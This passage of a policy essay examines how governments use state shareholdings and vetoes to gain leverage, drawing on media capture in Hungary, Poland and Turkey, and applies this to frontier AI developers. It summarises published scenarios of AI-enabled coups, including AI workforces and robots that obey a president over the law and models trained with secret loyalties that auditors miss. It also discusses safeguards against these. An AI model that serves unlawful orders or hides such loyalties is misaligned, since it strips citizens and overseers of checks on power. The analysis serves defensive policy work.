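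The prospect of a new government can also help a developer resist improper demands. In the earlier example of a data centre in a contested state, the developer gave in because the concession cost $300 million, while a 25% risk of refusal had an expected cost of $500 million. Now suppose the opposing party, if it won, would punish the developer for the concession with delays and lost contracts costing $500 million.

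> Cost of conceding at a 30% chance of a new government = $300 million + 30% × $500 million = $450 million
> Cost of conceding at a 60% chance = $300 million + 60% × $500 million = $600 million

The developer still concedes at 30%, but at 60% it is better off refusing. This protection depends on competitive elections and on fear of another government's retaliation, so it is a poor substitute for legal limits.

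A developer in this position also has a reason to influence who wins the presidency. If a friendly president is worth $2 billion more to it than a hostile one, raising the friendly candidate's chance of winning by one percentage point is worth $20 million. Independent courts and published grounds for refusal would reduce that incentive, because the developer's prospects would depend less on which party held the veto.

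## State shareholdings and democratic backsliding in Hungary, Poland and Turkey

Governments in Hungary, Poland and Turkey have weakened democratic checks in the past two decades, and each used companies it controlled to gain influence over the press. Voters removed the governments responsible in Poland in 2023 and in Hungary in April 2026. Recep Tayyip Erdoğan has led Turkey since 2003, first as prime minister and then as president.

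The governments of Hungary, Poland and Turkey used advertising budgets, bank loans, control of management and seizure, and none relied mainly on a golden share. Their record therefore helps show what a state can do with a veto alone and what requires more power.

### Hungary: advertising, friendly owners and foundations

Viktor Orbán returned to office in 2010 with two thirds of the seats in parliament, enough to amend the constitution without other parties' votes. His government used three kinds of state resource to influence the press. Ministries and state-owned companies bought advertising. State banks lent money to allied businessmen who were buying media companies. In 2015, for example, the state-owned Eximbank helped finance the film producer Andy Vajna's purchase of the channel TV2. Later, the government gave shares in large companies to foundations run by its supporters.

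The prime minister's Cabinet Office, under the minister Antal Rogán, controlled much of the state advertising. Transparency International, an anti-corruption group, obtained some of the office's 2025 contracts. 24.hu's *Rogán az Origóra 550, a Magyar Nemzetre 360 milliónyi állami hirdetési pénzt* (2026) reports that between April and December the office spent at least 9 billion forints (roughly €23 million) on advertising in print and online media close to Fidesz, Orbán's party. It bought the space through two companies owned by the businessman Gyula Balásy, who added a 15% commission. The true total was higher, because the figure excludes television, radio and county newspapers.

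| Outlet | Government advertising, April to December 2025 | What happened by late July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Origo | 557 million forints | Dismissed about half its newsroom |
| Mandiner | 390 million forints | Lost much of its online audience |
| Magyar Nemzet (print and online) | 363 million forints | Dismissed about half its newsroom and prepared to become a weekly |
| Bors (online) | 246 million forints | Closed |
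| Pesti Srácok | 199 million forints | Closed |

*Media Capture through Favor Exchange* (Szeidl and Szucs, 2021) provides the best evidence that political connections, rather than the reading habits of the government's voters, decided where Hungary's state-owned companies advertised. It compares their advertising with that of private companies and with newspapers' circulation. State-owned companies heavily favoured politically connected newspapers and billboards under right-wing governments, but not under left-wing ones.

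Newspapers that received state advertising covered government corruption less in return. Szeidl and Szucs found that the main connected newspaper covered corruption less than an opposition paper did until the connected paper's owner fell out publicly with Orbán in 2015. The state then moved its advertising elsewhere, and the difference in coverage disappeared. The readers had not changed overnight, so their tastes cannot easily explain the shift. The study doesn't measure how many votes the government gained from the reduced coverage.

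Some editors spoke openly about the arrangement. 444's *Az Origo fél év alatt félmilliárdot, a Pesti Srácok kétszázmilliót szakított* (2026) quotes György Szőllősi, editor of the sports daily Nemzeti Sport, who said that if Rogán's people gave money first and then asked for something, it was proper to do what they asked. Newspapers that did not support the government could also depend on its money. Journalists at Népszava, a left-wing daily, said that government advertising had paid for the printing and distribution it bought from Mediaworks, a publisher close to Fidesz, and that the paper fell into debt when the advertising stopped (HVG, *Népszava*, 2026).

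Bátorfy's *Egy autoriter médiarendszer felé* records that pro-government owners pooled 476 outlets in a single foundation, KESMA, on 28 November 2018. The group included every regional newspaper in Hungary, and the government exempted the merger from competition review. The public broadcaster received around 80 billion forints of public money in the first half of 2025 alone, according to the Heinrich Böll Foundation's *Hungary's media battlefield ahead of the 2026 election*. Hungary fell from 23rd place in Reporters Without Borders' press freedom index in 2010 to 74th in 2026, according to Reuters' *Orban's media empire crumbles after Hungary election defeat* (2026). Orbán's government denied putting pressure on the media.

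In 2020 the government gave 10% of the oil company MOL and 10% of the drug maker Richter to the Mathias Corvinus Collegium (MCC), a college whose board was chaired by Viktor Orbán's political director, Balázs Orbán (no relation). In 2026 MCC expected about 37 billion forints in dividends from the two companies, roughly four times the advertising spending recorded in the Cabinet Office contracts for nine months. 24.hu's *Az MCC közölte, hogy kész az együttműködésre a Tisza-kétharmad által dominált parlamenttel* (2026) estimates that the network of politically active foundations, which includes MCC's, had assets of at least 617 billion forints.

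Changing the rules for these foundations took a two-thirds majority, so if Fidesz had lost an election to opponents who fell short of that, the money would have stayed with its supporters. This was a more ambitious protection against defeat than limiting a successor's powers.

Resistance came mostly from outside the state. The European Union froze funds to Hungary over rule-of-law concerns and stopped new research and exchange grants to the foundations. In 2020 more than 70 journalists left Index, then Hungary's largest news site, after its editor was dismissed. Many of them founded Telex with readers' donations. On 12 April 2026 Péter Magyar's Tisza party won the election with a two-thirds majority in parliament.

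### What the 2026 election changed in Hungary

Magyar used state leverage before he took office. MOL had brought its annual meeting forward to two days before the election and approved a dividend of 241 billion forints, of which MCC was to receive almost 25 billion. Magyar said he expected the company not to pay MCC. Five days after the vote, his team met MOL's executives, and MOL postponed the whole dividend. 444's *Az MCC közleményt adott ki arról, hogy nyitott a párbeszédre* (2026) reports that Richter's managers also postponed the payment to the foundations. Magyar had no legal right to stop either payment, but both companies knew he would soon be writing the laws.

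The pro-Orbán press shrank quickly. By July, Mediaworks was turning 12 of its county dailies into weeklies and planning about 200 more redundancies, according to Népszava's *Folytatódik a Mediaworks leépítése, újabb 200 embert küldhetnek el* (2026). These cuts strongly suggest that many of these outlets could not have survived on readers and private advertisers, although some advertisers may have left because the outlets' political allies had lost power.

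On 31 August the new government dissolved MCC's foundation and several others. The finance ministry's votes in MOL rose from 8 to 124,920,950, or 15.24% of the total (Világgazdaság's *Hivatalos tőzsdei bejelentést tett a Mol szerda este* (2026)). The state also took over MCC's 10% stake in Richter (Portfolio.hu's *Ismét tulajdonos lett a magyar állam a Richterben* (2026)). Corvinus University's foundation owns another 10% of MOL, and the government plans to dissolve that foundation in 2027.

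Korányi G. Tamás, a stock-market analyst interviewed in Infostart's *Tőzsdei szakértő* (2026), expects the university foundation to vote with the ministry until then. Together they would have about 27.5% of the votes, excluding the shares MOL owns in itself. Shareholders with only 55 to 60% of the votes usually attend MOL's meetings.

> State's share of votes cast at 60% attendance = 27.5 ÷ 60 ≈ 46%
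> State's share of votes cast at 55% attendance = 27.5 ÷ 55 = 50%

Magyar's government can nearly decide a vote at Hungary's largest oil company by itself. It holds its shares openly, and the finance minister answers to parliament for them, which is an improvement on a private foundation run by a politician. But the change has also concentrated direct control in a government with a two-thirds majority.

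The media reforms show the same tension. In June parliament adopted a new public-media law by 145 votes to 39. A nine-member council will own the public media companies, with three members chosen by the governing party's deputies, three by the opposition's and three by professional organisations, according to Digi24's *Sistemul instituțional al mass-media publice va fi în totalitate transformat în Ungaria*. This places a real limit on the government, but *Hungary’s initial media reforms are promising but lasting safeguards still needed* (2026), by the press freedom group CPJ, criticises the speed of the law and the lack of meaningful public consultation beforehand. In July, CPJ still listed fair rules for state advertising among the reforms to come. Magyar has promised a moratorium on such advertising, but that promise would be easier to reverse than a rule on how the state spends its advertising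 money.

### Poland: an oil company buys the regional press

In December 2020 the Polish oil company Orlen announced that it was buying Polska Press from the German publisher Verlagsgruppe Passau. Polska Press owned over 20 daily newspapers and about 150 regional weeklies, with an estimated 17 million readers (Webnoviny.sk's *Poľský ropný gigant kupuje mediálnu skupinu Polska Press*).

The Polish state owned only about 27.5% of Orlen at the time, but the company's charter stopped any other shareholder from casting more than 10% of the votes. This let the government, led by the Law and Justice party, choose who ran the company. Orlen's chief executive, Daniel Obajtek, who had a reputation for loyalty to the party, presented the purchase as good business, saying that the publisher's 17.4 million online readers would help Orlen to sell more and analyse customer data. An oil company can use customer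 data, but Orlen could have bought advertising without buying newspapers. The deal also suited Jarosław Kaczyński, the party's leader, who wanted to reduce foreign ownership of the media.

Poland's competition authority, whose head the prime minister appoints, approved Orlen's purchase in February 2021. The human rights ombudsman, Adam Bodnar, appealed to a court in Warsaw, arguing that the authority should have considered the danger to press freedom. In April the court suspended the approval while it considered his case. But Orlen had already completed the purchase in March, and it kept using its rights as owner. By the end of the year it had replaced most of the editors-in-chief of the regional dailies.

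A week after the court's order, the Constitutional Tribunal, which Law and Justice had filled with its own nominees, ruled that Bodnar could not stay in office beyond his term while parliament looked for a successor. The case over his term had begun months earlier, so the ruling was not simply a reaction to his appeal. In June 2022 the Warsaw court rejected the appeal, holding in effect that competition law did not let the authority block a merger to protect press freedom.

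State-controlled companies other than Orlen also affected the press. Tadeusz Kowalski, a media economist at the University of Warsaw, found that after 2015 state-controlled companies moved advertising from critical newspapers to pro-government ones, much as Hungarian companies had. In 2023 OSCE election observers concluded that Law and Justice had a clear advantage because of its influence over public media and state resources, though the party still lost its majority.

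Poland's next government inherited the newspapers as well as the boards whose turnover Totleben and colleagues measured. In December 2023 the new culture minister used his powers as sole shareholder to dismiss the heads of public television and radio, bypassing a media council that Law and Justice had set up and still dominated. He was trying to undo political control of the broadcasters, but he used the same ownership power that makes such control possible. Polish lawyers disagreed about whether this was legal.

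Polska Press also got new leadership after Orlen changed its own chief executive. In February 2026, two years after the change of government, Orlen still owned the publisher, which it had taken three months to buy. Orlen's chief executive, Ireneusz Fąfara, said that revenue had risen and costs were falling, which he hoped would make it easier to get Polska Press out of the group, according to Do Rzeczy's *Duża spółka medialna na sprzedaż. Koncern ujawnia*.

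### Turkey: seizures, state loans and a wealth fund

Turkey's Savings Deposit Insurance Fund (TMSF) protects depositors when banks fail, and it can take over companies belonging to a failed bank's owners to recover the money. In 2007 it seized the newspaper Sabah and the television channel ATV, saying that their owner had hidden an agreement with a former banker who owed the fund money. It then sold both to Çalık Holding, the only bidder, for $1.1 billion. Erdoğan's son-in-law, Berat Albayrak, was Çalık's chief executive, and two state-owned banks lent the company $750 million, about two thirds of the price.

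The Turkish government's largest rival in the media was the Doğan group, which tax authorities fined about $2.5 billion in 2009. The group sold some newspapers over the next few years. In 2018 it sold the rest of its main media business, including the newspaper Hürriyet and the channel CNN Türk, to the pro-government Demirören family. The state-owned Ziraat Bank lent the family money for the purchase, and press reports put the loan at between $675 million and $750 million. Doğan's owner could legally have refused to sell, but the 2009 fine had already shown him how expensive a dispute with the government could be.

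After a failed coup in July 2016, emergency decrees put Turkey's Savings Deposit Insurance Fund (TMSF) in charge of companies when prosecutors accused their owners of supporting Fethullah Gülen, the preacher whom the government blamed for the coup. The fund ended up managing about a thousand companies with roughly 50,000 employees. Such takeovers continued after the state of emergency ended. In September 2025 a court put the TMSF in charge of Can Holding, which owned the broadcasters Habertürk and Show TV, during a money-laundering investigation. In October the fund took over the opposition channel Tele1 after prosecutors accused its editor of espionage.

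The government also created a sovereign wealth fund in 2016 and gave it Ziraat Bank, the state's 49% stake in Turkish Airlines and other large assets. Erdoğan appointed himself chairman in September 2018. The fund is exempt from audit by the Court of Accounts, the country's public auditor, although outside auditors check its books and a parliamentary committee sees their reports. The fund now controls Türk Telekom and Turkcell, two of the country's three mobile operators. It controls Turkcell with only 26% of the shares, because some of them carry the right to nominate five of the nine directors.

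Turkey also has conventional golden shares. The privatisation authority holds a single Class C share in Turkish Airlines, and the director representing that share must approve decisions such as a merger or liquidation. The Treasury holds a similar share in Türk Telekom, which covers changes to the charter and transfers of control. There is no well-documented case of the government using either share against its political opponents. It had little reason to, since it could appoint most of the managers anyway.

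The Turkish government could restrict what Turks read online without its telecoms shares. When the authorities slowed down social media in Istanbul in March 2025, after police arrested the mayor, Ekrem İmamoğlu, they used powers over every internet provider, including private ones such as Vodafone.

Turkey's Constitutional Court sometimes ruled for journalists, and the European Court of Human Rights often did, but lower courts and the government ignored or delayed several important judgments. The opposition still won Istanbul and Ankara in the local elections of 2019 and 2024. Erdoğan's government has kept national power, unlike the Hungarian and Polish governments, and his most prominent rival has been in prison since March 2025.

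### Did state ownership cause the backsliding?

In Hungary and Poland, most of the largest operations using state shareholdings came after the governments had weakened the courts. This timing suggests that the shareholdings did not drive the backsliding.

| Country | State holdings | When the government weakened the courts | Main operations against the press |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hungary | State banks and companies existed before 2010 | 2010 to 2013 | Media purchases from about 2014, KESMA in 2018 |
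| Poland | The state's stake in Orlen existed before 2015 | From late 2015 | Polska Press, 2020 to 2021 |
| Turkey | State banks existed long before Erdoğan | Mainly 2010 and 2016 | Sabah and ATV in 2007 and 2008, Doğan in 2018 |

In Hungary, Orbán's government first gained a two-thirds majority, then limited what the Constitutional Court could review and added its own nominees to the court. Fidesz also chose every member of the new media council. Szabolcs Panyi, an investigative reporter quoted by CNN, thinks the most important changes to the media then came on the "business side". Independent courts and regulators might have stopped some of the business deals, so the earlier legal changes may also have mattered. Urbán (2024), in *The Restructuring of the Hungarian Media System*, argues that no single factor explains the transformation, and that changes of ownership, state advertising and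 pressure on journalists reinforced one another.

Turkey fits the sequence less well. When state banks financed the sale of Sabah and ATV, the courts were still independent enough to consider banning Erdoğan's party, which narrowly survived the case in 2008. His government used public credit to build a friendly press, which then supported the 2010 constitutional referendum that gave the government more influence over judicial appointments. State ownership of banks therefore probably helped weaken the courts, as well as benefiting from their weakening.

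How different governments used the same companies is better evidence than the dates. The Hungarian state owned advertisers under both left-wing and right-wing governments, but Szeidl and Szucs found the heavy bias only under the right. State ownership made the favours possible, but it does not explain why only some governments gave them.

Defenders of the ownership explanation can reasonably reply that a large state sector leaves fewer private companies that can afford to advertise in a critical newspaper, so a ruling party that turns against the press will meet less resistance. The collapse of pro-Orbán outlets in 2026 suggests that public money mattered a great deal. But those outlets did not keep Orbán in power, nor did the Polish regional press do so for Law and Justice. Ownership gave both parties an unfair advantage, but a sufficiently unpopular government could still lose an election.

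### Norway's state shareholdings

Norway is a counterexample. The state owns all of the public broadcaster NRK, 67% of the oil company Equinor, about 54% of the largest telecoms company, Telenor, and 34% of the largest bank, DNB. Yet Norway came first in the press freedom index every year from 2017 to 2025.

The state's stake in DNB works partly as a veto. Under Norwegian company law, a shareholder with more than a third of the votes can block a merger or a change to the company's charter. Successive governments have kept a stake of that size largely to keep the bank's head office in Norway. This arrangement is close to what supporters of a golden share want for a frontier developer, and there is no sign that it has damaged Norwegian democracy.

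Norway has several rules that separate state ownership from political favour. Ministers vote the state's shares at shareholder meetings but do not sit on company boards. Parliament has to approve major changes in the state's holdings, and an auditor who reports to parliament examines how ministers manage them. A media law forbids owners to overrule an editor on editorial questions, so a state-controlled company like Poland's Orlen could buy a Norwegian newspaper but could not lawfully dictate what it printed. The state also subsidises newspapers, but mostly according to published criteria such as circulation, whereas Rogán's office in Hungary could choose which newspapers received its advertising.

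Norwegian ministers do intervene in companies the state partly owns. In 2015 the trade minister, Monica Mæland, said she had lost confidence in Telenor's chairman over what he had told the government about corruption at a company in which Telenor held shares. He resigned the same day. Like Lutnick's phone call to US Steel, this was informal pressure on a company with other shareholders, but Mæland gave her reasons publicly and parliament could question her about them.

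Norway is a counterexample to the claim that large state shareholdings lead to backsliding by themselves. It does not prove that state ownership is harmless. Norway was a stable and fairly equal democracy before it found oil, so the same holdings might be much more dangerous elsewhere. It is also only one country, chosen here because it is a success.

### What the governments could have done with only a veto

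Most of these operations required more than a right to refuse.

| What the government did | What it needed | Would a veto have been enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Directed advertising to friendly newspapers | A budget and control of state companies' managers | No |
| Gave MOL and Richter shares to foundations | Ownership of the shares and a friendly parliament | No |
| Bought Polska Press and replaced its editors | Control of Orlen's management | No |
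| Financed friendly buyers of Turkish media | State-owned banks | No |
| Took over opposition broadcasters in Turkey | Seizure powers and compliant courts | No |
| Kept foreign companies from controlling MOL | A law limiting takeovers | Yes |

OMV's failed bid for MOL is the clearest example of a veto working as its supporters promise. In 2007 the Austrian company, which owned about a fifth of MOL, offered to buy the rest. Hungary's parliament, under a left-wing government, passed a law that made such takeovers much harder. OMV sold its shares in 2009 to a Russian company, Surgutneftegas, which could never exercise its rights as an owner. The Hungarian state bought the stake for €1.88 billion in 2011 (Világgazdaság, *Mi lesz az MCC részvényeivel?*, 2026).

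The state had also owned a golden share in MOL, but gave up its special rights around the same time, under pressure from the European Commission. The golden share was converted into eight ordinary shares, which were all the state kept when it gave its much larger stake to the foundations. The state therefore had no golden share in MOL during Orbán's second period in office. His government later gave MCC, a political foundation, part of the stake it had bought from Surgutneftegas to defend MOL against a foreign owner.

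A veto over mergers did more direct damage to the Hungarian press. In 2011 the media council refused to let two foreign publishers, Ringier and Axel Springer, merge their Hungarian businesses. The two merged them in 2014 after selling a group of newspapers, including the leading opposition daily, Népszabadság, to an Austrian investor. The investor's company, Mediaworks, closed Népszabadság in October 2016, citing losses, and a company linked to Orbán's friend Lőrinc Mészáros bought Mediaworks a few weeks later. In 2017 the council also blocked the broadcaster RTL from buying the publisher of 24.hu, saying the deal threatened media diversity.

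One year later the government let 476 friendly outlets merge into KESMA without any competition review. Each of the council's refusals to approve a merger might have been defensible alone, because fewer owners usually means less diversity. Alongside the exemption, the refusals look like a way to decide which media companies could grow. The council could not make a newspaper loyal to the government, and Népszabadság would not have closed without an owner willing to close it. But refusing some mergers and allowing others helped government-friendly owners gain control of newspapers.

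Poland's competition authority only approved the Orlen deal. Its approval shows that a veto offers no protection when the official who holds it owes his job to the government that wants the deal. In the second-lock calculation, that official was a partner in the attempt. A court that the government did not control suspended the approval, but by then Orlen already owned the newspapers.

### How far an AI developer resembles these companies

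A frontier developer has the kind of reach that helped make newspapers and telecoms companies attractive to these governments. Anthropic says it had deployed Fable to hundreds of millions of people, far more than the 17 million readers of Polska Press. A change in how a model answers political questions could reach all of its users at once, without an editor in each town having to agree. The change would also be harder to notice than a new editor at a Polish regional paper. Even auditors with prior knowledge struggled to find the loyalties that Lamerton and Roger had planted in their test models.

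Developers also depend on the state, but less than the Hungarian press did. The Hungarian outlet Pesti Srácok closed within months of losing its political patrons. Developers need export licences, permits for data centres and sometimes government contracts, but most of their income comes from private customers, which is why Anthropic could withstand losing the Pentagon agreement. A developer that came to rely on public financing for its computing capacity would be in a much weaker position.

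AI developers also face more competition than Hungary's county newspapers did. A Hungarian who disliked her county newspaper had no other county newspaper to buy, but a customer who distrusts an American model can use another American one, or a Chinese one whose weights are public. This protection would matter less inside a government or an army, where officials choose the model and everyone else has to work with it. An AI workforce might also replace many of the people who run a ministry, which a newspaper group could not do.

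The journalists who left Index founded Telex with donations and a website. Engineers who leave a frontier developer in protest take valuable knowledge with them, but they need billions of dollars of computing capacity to build a comparable model. If a government controlled the leading developers, or decided who could get the chips, these engineers would find it far harder to start an independent competitor than the Telex journalists did.

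## How control of a frontier developer could serve an executive power grab

Viktor Orbán's government relied on officials, bankers and editors to carry out its wishes, and it left office when it lost an election. A head of government with the kind of obedient AI workforce Forethought describes might depend on far fewer people, and even a general strike might not stop him.

Suppose an unlawful order needs the cooperation of 100 people. Each has a 5% chance of refusing, and one refusal is enough to stop it.

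> Chance that nobody refuses, with 100 people = 0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.6%
> Chance that nobody refuses, with 5 people = 0.95⁵ ≈ 77%

In practice, an order can still be carried out if a few people refuse, and people are influenced by what their colleagues do, but a leader who needs five people to carry it out is clearly much freer than one who needs 100. He gains this freedom only when AI replaces people completely. In the Future of Life Institute Podcast's *How AI Could Help Overthrow Governments (with Tom Davidson)*, Davidson calls this point a "phase shift", because a leader whose officials use AI still needs the officials.

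### How a president could get obedient institutions

Forethought's scenario for the civil service goes like this:

1. A popular president announces that AI systems will work throughout the executive branch. He wants them to put his directives first and make only minimal checks for legality.
2. The media protest and some officials resign, but he goes ahead.
3. AI systems loyal to him replace human staff.
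4. Judges, under pressure from him, let the automation continue.

A president who controlled a frontier developer would be more powerful without any new law. Governments leave many legal powers unused because they lack staff, and cheap AI labour would let the president watch more people and prosecute more opponents. The danger is greatest in bodies meant to check the president, such as electoral commissions. Davidson adds that a president could avoid a fight over dismissals by creating new agencies, run by AI, that gradually take over the work of the old ones.

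The military scenario begins with a foreign threat:

1. Tensions with a rival power rise, and military officials buy AI-controlled robots to replace soldiers.
2. The head of state argues that the robots should obey him because he is commander-in-chief. Fear of falling behind the rival discourages careful testing.
3. The robots' developers train them to follow both the law and his orders, but do not settle which comes first.
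4. He gives an illegal order, and in some circumstances the robots carry it out.

A president seeking to seize power would not have to automate the whole army. Forethought points out that coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening. The president might not need much violence either. In AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson expects such a president to ignore one limit on presidential power after another, and to send drones to clear protesters if they object. Davidson thinks a robot army loyal to the president would violate the intention of the US Constitution, but is not confident that its text forbids one.

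A head of state could also start with the AI developers. In another Forethought scenario, he puts all frontier development under a new agency and keeps the best systems for himself. He uses them to help his party win landslide elections and to bring selective lawsuits against opponents. He then uses them for a cyberattack on critical infrastructure, blames a foreign power, takes emergency powers and eventually dissolves the legislature. Davidson considers this path less certain than the one through loyal soldiers and officials. He thinks the most obvious use of exclusive access would be to get advice on getting loyal systems deployed.

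### What he would need from a developer

A president on one of these paths might need four things from a developer: systems that obey him rather than the law, early or sole access to the strongest models, enough computing capacity, and silence from staff. The table compares the state powers that could help him get them. The comparison is based on a golden share like the one in US Steel and an emergency order under the Defense Production Act.

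| Need | Golden share | Release veto | Emergency order | Contracts and command | Who could refuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Systems that obey him over the law | Only as the price of consent to a merger or a move | As the price of approving a release | A demand to drop contract limits or retrain a model | A requirement in a government contract | Developers, judges, Congress |
| Early or sole access | No | A demand that the public wait while agencies use the model | Priority over other customers | Paid early access | Developers, by suing or declining a contract |
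| Computing capacity | Keeps data centres open but does not assign them | Only as the price of approval | Allocation of data centres | Purchase of capacity | Judges, or Congress by withholding money |
| Silence from staff | No | Secrecy terms for tests | Little help | Classification and security clearances | Individual employees |

An executive trying to seize power would not need a veto to get obedient systems. The army could require obedience by contract, and if one developer refused, as Anthropic did over two military uses, another might agree. A release veto would make refusal more expensive, because he could hold back the models a developer wanted to sell to private customers until it gave the army what he wanted. A golden share would let him do this only when the company needed consent for a listed act. An order to retrain a model would be more direct but have the weakest legal basis.

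A release veto would help a president most by giving him exclusive access to the newest models. A developer's own staff normally have its newest model before anyone else, and Davidson notes that a head of state would have to intervene substantially to get a similar advantage. If the president blocked a public release, only the developer's staff and the agencies testing the model could use it. If his veto also covered use inside the company, as Amodei proposed in November, he could exclude the staff too. His agencies might then be the only users, unless the same rule bound the government.

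The amount of computing capacity he needed would depend on how widely AI had spread by then. Forethought estimates that by 2030 an AI company could probably afford to run millions or billions of AI workers, if each used computing power as efficiently as a human brain. Each could work about five times as many hours as a person. If he wanted to replace two million civil servants:

> AI workers needed = 2,000,000 ÷ 5 = 400,000

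That would take 40% of the capacity of a company able to run a million AI workers, but only 0.04% of the capacity of one able to run a billion. He could simply buy that capacity from the larger company. To get it from the smaller one, he might need an allocation order, which a judge could suspend, or a large budget, which Congress could refuse. He would need much more capacity to outdo everyone else in weapons research.

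A president who acts openly depends less on employees' silence. Davidson points out that a chief executive has to hide an AI system's secret loyalty from every future auditor, whereas a president can publicly claim that the army's systems ought to obey him. The president would still need secrecy for a hidden project or an attack on his own country's infrastructure. Classification would provide much of it, because employees with security clearances risk prosecution if they reveal secrets. They could still resign, and sometimes lawfully report to Congress. But if AI took over the developer's research, few employees would know anything worth reporting.

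### Several suppliers

Forethought wants armies to use AI from several independent developers. Davidson's example is a robot that one company's model controls and another company's model can shut down. The companies could also check each other's systems for secret loyalties. Buying robots from several manufacturers would not provide these safeguards if all the robots used the same developer's AI.

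The benefit depends on whether a president needs one supplier or all of them. Suppose two developers each have an independent 80% chance of refusing to build a system that would obey unlawful orders.

> Chance that he fails if either developer will do = 0.8 × 0.8 = 64%
> Chance that he fails if he needs both = 1 − 0.2 × 0.2 = 96%

Two suppliers are a much better check on the president if every robot needs systems from both. However, his officials choose what the army buys, and they could choose robots that each need only one supplier's system. If both developers accept a contract that puts his orders first, the shutdown system will obey him too.

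Dividing the work can also make it harder to hold anyone responsible. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) compares six AI systems used under different governments, including those of the United States and China. It finds that fragmented systems spread accountability among many parties, which helps the systems become entrenched. Centralised systems run by executive authorities often escape formal oversight altogether, particularly in military and security institutions. The findings concern surveillance and control in general, not coups, but they are a reason to name one official who answers for the whole system.

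### AI that refuses unlawful orders

If human refusal protects democracy, developers could try to build the same refusal into the systems that replace people. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes this for AI agents, defined as systems that can perform computer-based tasks as competently as human experts. An earlier essay, *Law-Following AI 1*, describes a system that would rigorously follow a defined set of laws as if it were a person subject to them, even if whoever gave it orders wanted it to break them.

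Ordinary law places duties on people and companies, so the proposal for law-following AI has to explain how a machine could have them. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (Hernandez Delgado, 2025) identifies the proposal's central innovation as giving AI agents legal duties without the full rights of a legal person. An AI soldier could then have a duty not to fire on peaceful protesters without gaining a right to own property.

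*AI Agents Must Follow the Law* (O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes that officials verify that AI agents will obey the law even when told to break it, before entrusting them with government power. This would be a large change for armies because, according to Forethought, today's military AI systems only follow instructions, and their human operators are responsible for legality.

Law-following AI would be least reliable in a constitutional crisis, when the president, Congress and the courts may disagree about what the law is. Forethought considers several ways for a system to decide:

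- It could follow the intentions of whoever wrote its instructions, but that would give the authors enormous power.
- It could predict what a court would decide, but the judges might themselves support a coup.
- It could interpret the text for itself, but it might then accept a loophole that nobody had foreseen.

Davidson suggests predicting what Supreme Court judges would decide if they were acting reasonably and in good faith. He admits this standard is imprecise, but thinks AI could work with such standards much as people do.

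A patient leader could also change the law first. Orbán amended Hungary's constitution, so a law-following civil service might have helped him carry out many of his plans. Conversely, AI might enforce the law too rigidly. AXRP's host, Daniel Filan, observes that the United States was founded by breaking British law. Davidson concedes that even a careful version of law-following AI could prevent some desirable changes.

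After the D.C. Circuit's ruling against Anthropic, a developer that trained a robot to reject orders it considered illegal might also be designated a supply-chain risk under American procurement law, unless Congress required such refusals.

O'Keefe and colleagues call their account "only a first step". More than forty scholars worked on these questions in August 2025. LawAI's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026) summarises their discussions but does not claim that they reached a consensus.

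### Courts, staff and the legislature

A judge can order a president to stop, but needs other people to enforce the order. If the police and the army consisted mainly of AI systems loyal to the president, the ruling might have no effect. Forethought suggests limits within the chain of command. Junior officers could each control a small group of AI weapons, so that a general would have to give orders through them. Alternatively, orders to a large group could require approval from several officials, and a court could veto unlawful ones. A separate off-switch that did not depend on the AI's judgment would let people stop the weapons as a last resort.

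Employees can act earlier, while a developer is still training a system. Davidson wants them to decide in advance what would make them speak out, and to look for positive evidence that nobody is training a model to serve one person. He is wary of secret sabotage, even to prevent a hidden loyalty, because it resembles secretly giving a model that loyalty.

Legislators need access to the models as well as reports about them. Forethought recommends giving members of all major parties information about what frontier models can do. If developers withhold a model with exceptional strategic abilities from the public, representatives of every party should still be able to use it. They could ask the model how a president might misuse it. This will not help much if the president's party controls the legislature and does not want to know. This is less of a problem in the United States for the next two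 years, because Democrats will control Congress.

80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* points out that people in authority may remove a safeguard when it becomes inconvenient. Forethought replies that a government cannot change a supplier's terms of service by itself, and that some leaders would seize power only if an easy opportunity arose. The second reply is stronger, because a government that dislikes a supplier's terms can often find another supplier, while a leader who has to dismantle several safeguards gives opponents more time to notice.

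### Whether to merge developers into one project

Some proposals would bring frontier development into a single state-backed project, and according to Forethought a US congressional commission has called for a "Manhattan Project" for AI. Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson examine the idea in Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024). AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, which roughly means AI that can match people at most intellectual tasks. They compare the effects on racing, security and power:

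- **Racing:** A merger would end commercial races between Western developers, but also their incentive to compete on safety. Pooling computing capacity might increase America's lead over China and leave more time for a pause. China might respond by merging its own developers.
- **Security:** A single project would have fewer systems to protect and more help from the government. It would also be a more attractive target.
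- **Power:** No rival would have the expertise and the motive to expose wrongdoing, and the project would have less reason to sell its best models to the public. It would also work more closely with the president.

Hadshar and Davidson are very uncertain, but their best guess is that centralising AI development in a single project would probably do more harm than good because it would concentrate power. Rules could require the project to share its models and submit to oversight, but the government could change those rules, whereas a company that competes for customers has to sell good models to survive. They say they could be wrong if the government can protect only one project from theft, if regulation fails to restrain races between companies, or if an AI takeover is a much greater danger than they think.

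In 2025 Davidson said on the AXRP podcast that a carefully designed single project could reduce the risk of a coup compared with current arrangements. He argued that very little now restrains company leaders or stops a president from demanding models without safeguards. He would still prefer several regulated developers. *AI Centralization and the One Ring*, a deliberately one-sided case against centralisation, concedes that having several developers may make it harder to maintain high safety standards.

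One compromise in Hadshar and Davidson's paper would limit the central project to pretraining and safety tests. Private companies would adapt and sell its models, preserving some competition. On Forethought's podcast, Hadshar has also discussed an international project, including voting rules for a US-led coalition. If other members had real votes, a president would need their consent as well.

With a golden share that covered mergers, a president worried about concentrated power could stop two leading developers from merging, but the same power would also let a president who wanted a single obedient supplier approve the merger and block competing deals. Hungary's government did much the same when it allowed friendly media companies to combine while its media council blocked other mergers. The president could not order companies to merge, but if the share also covered new capital, he could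 make it difficult for them to raise money separately.

### How likely is it?

In 2025 Davidson put the chance of an AI-enabled coup in the United States at 10%, but called the number "very made up". He reasoned that a few companies will probably develop extremely capable AI and that their leaders will probably want more influence. He then suggested a chance of about 40% for each of two further steps, that someone decides to do something egregious and that the plan works. The Cognitive Revolution's *What if Humans Weaponize Superintelligence*, which introduces another interview with him, also gives 10%, but over the next 30 years and without naming a country.

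> 40% × 40% = 16%

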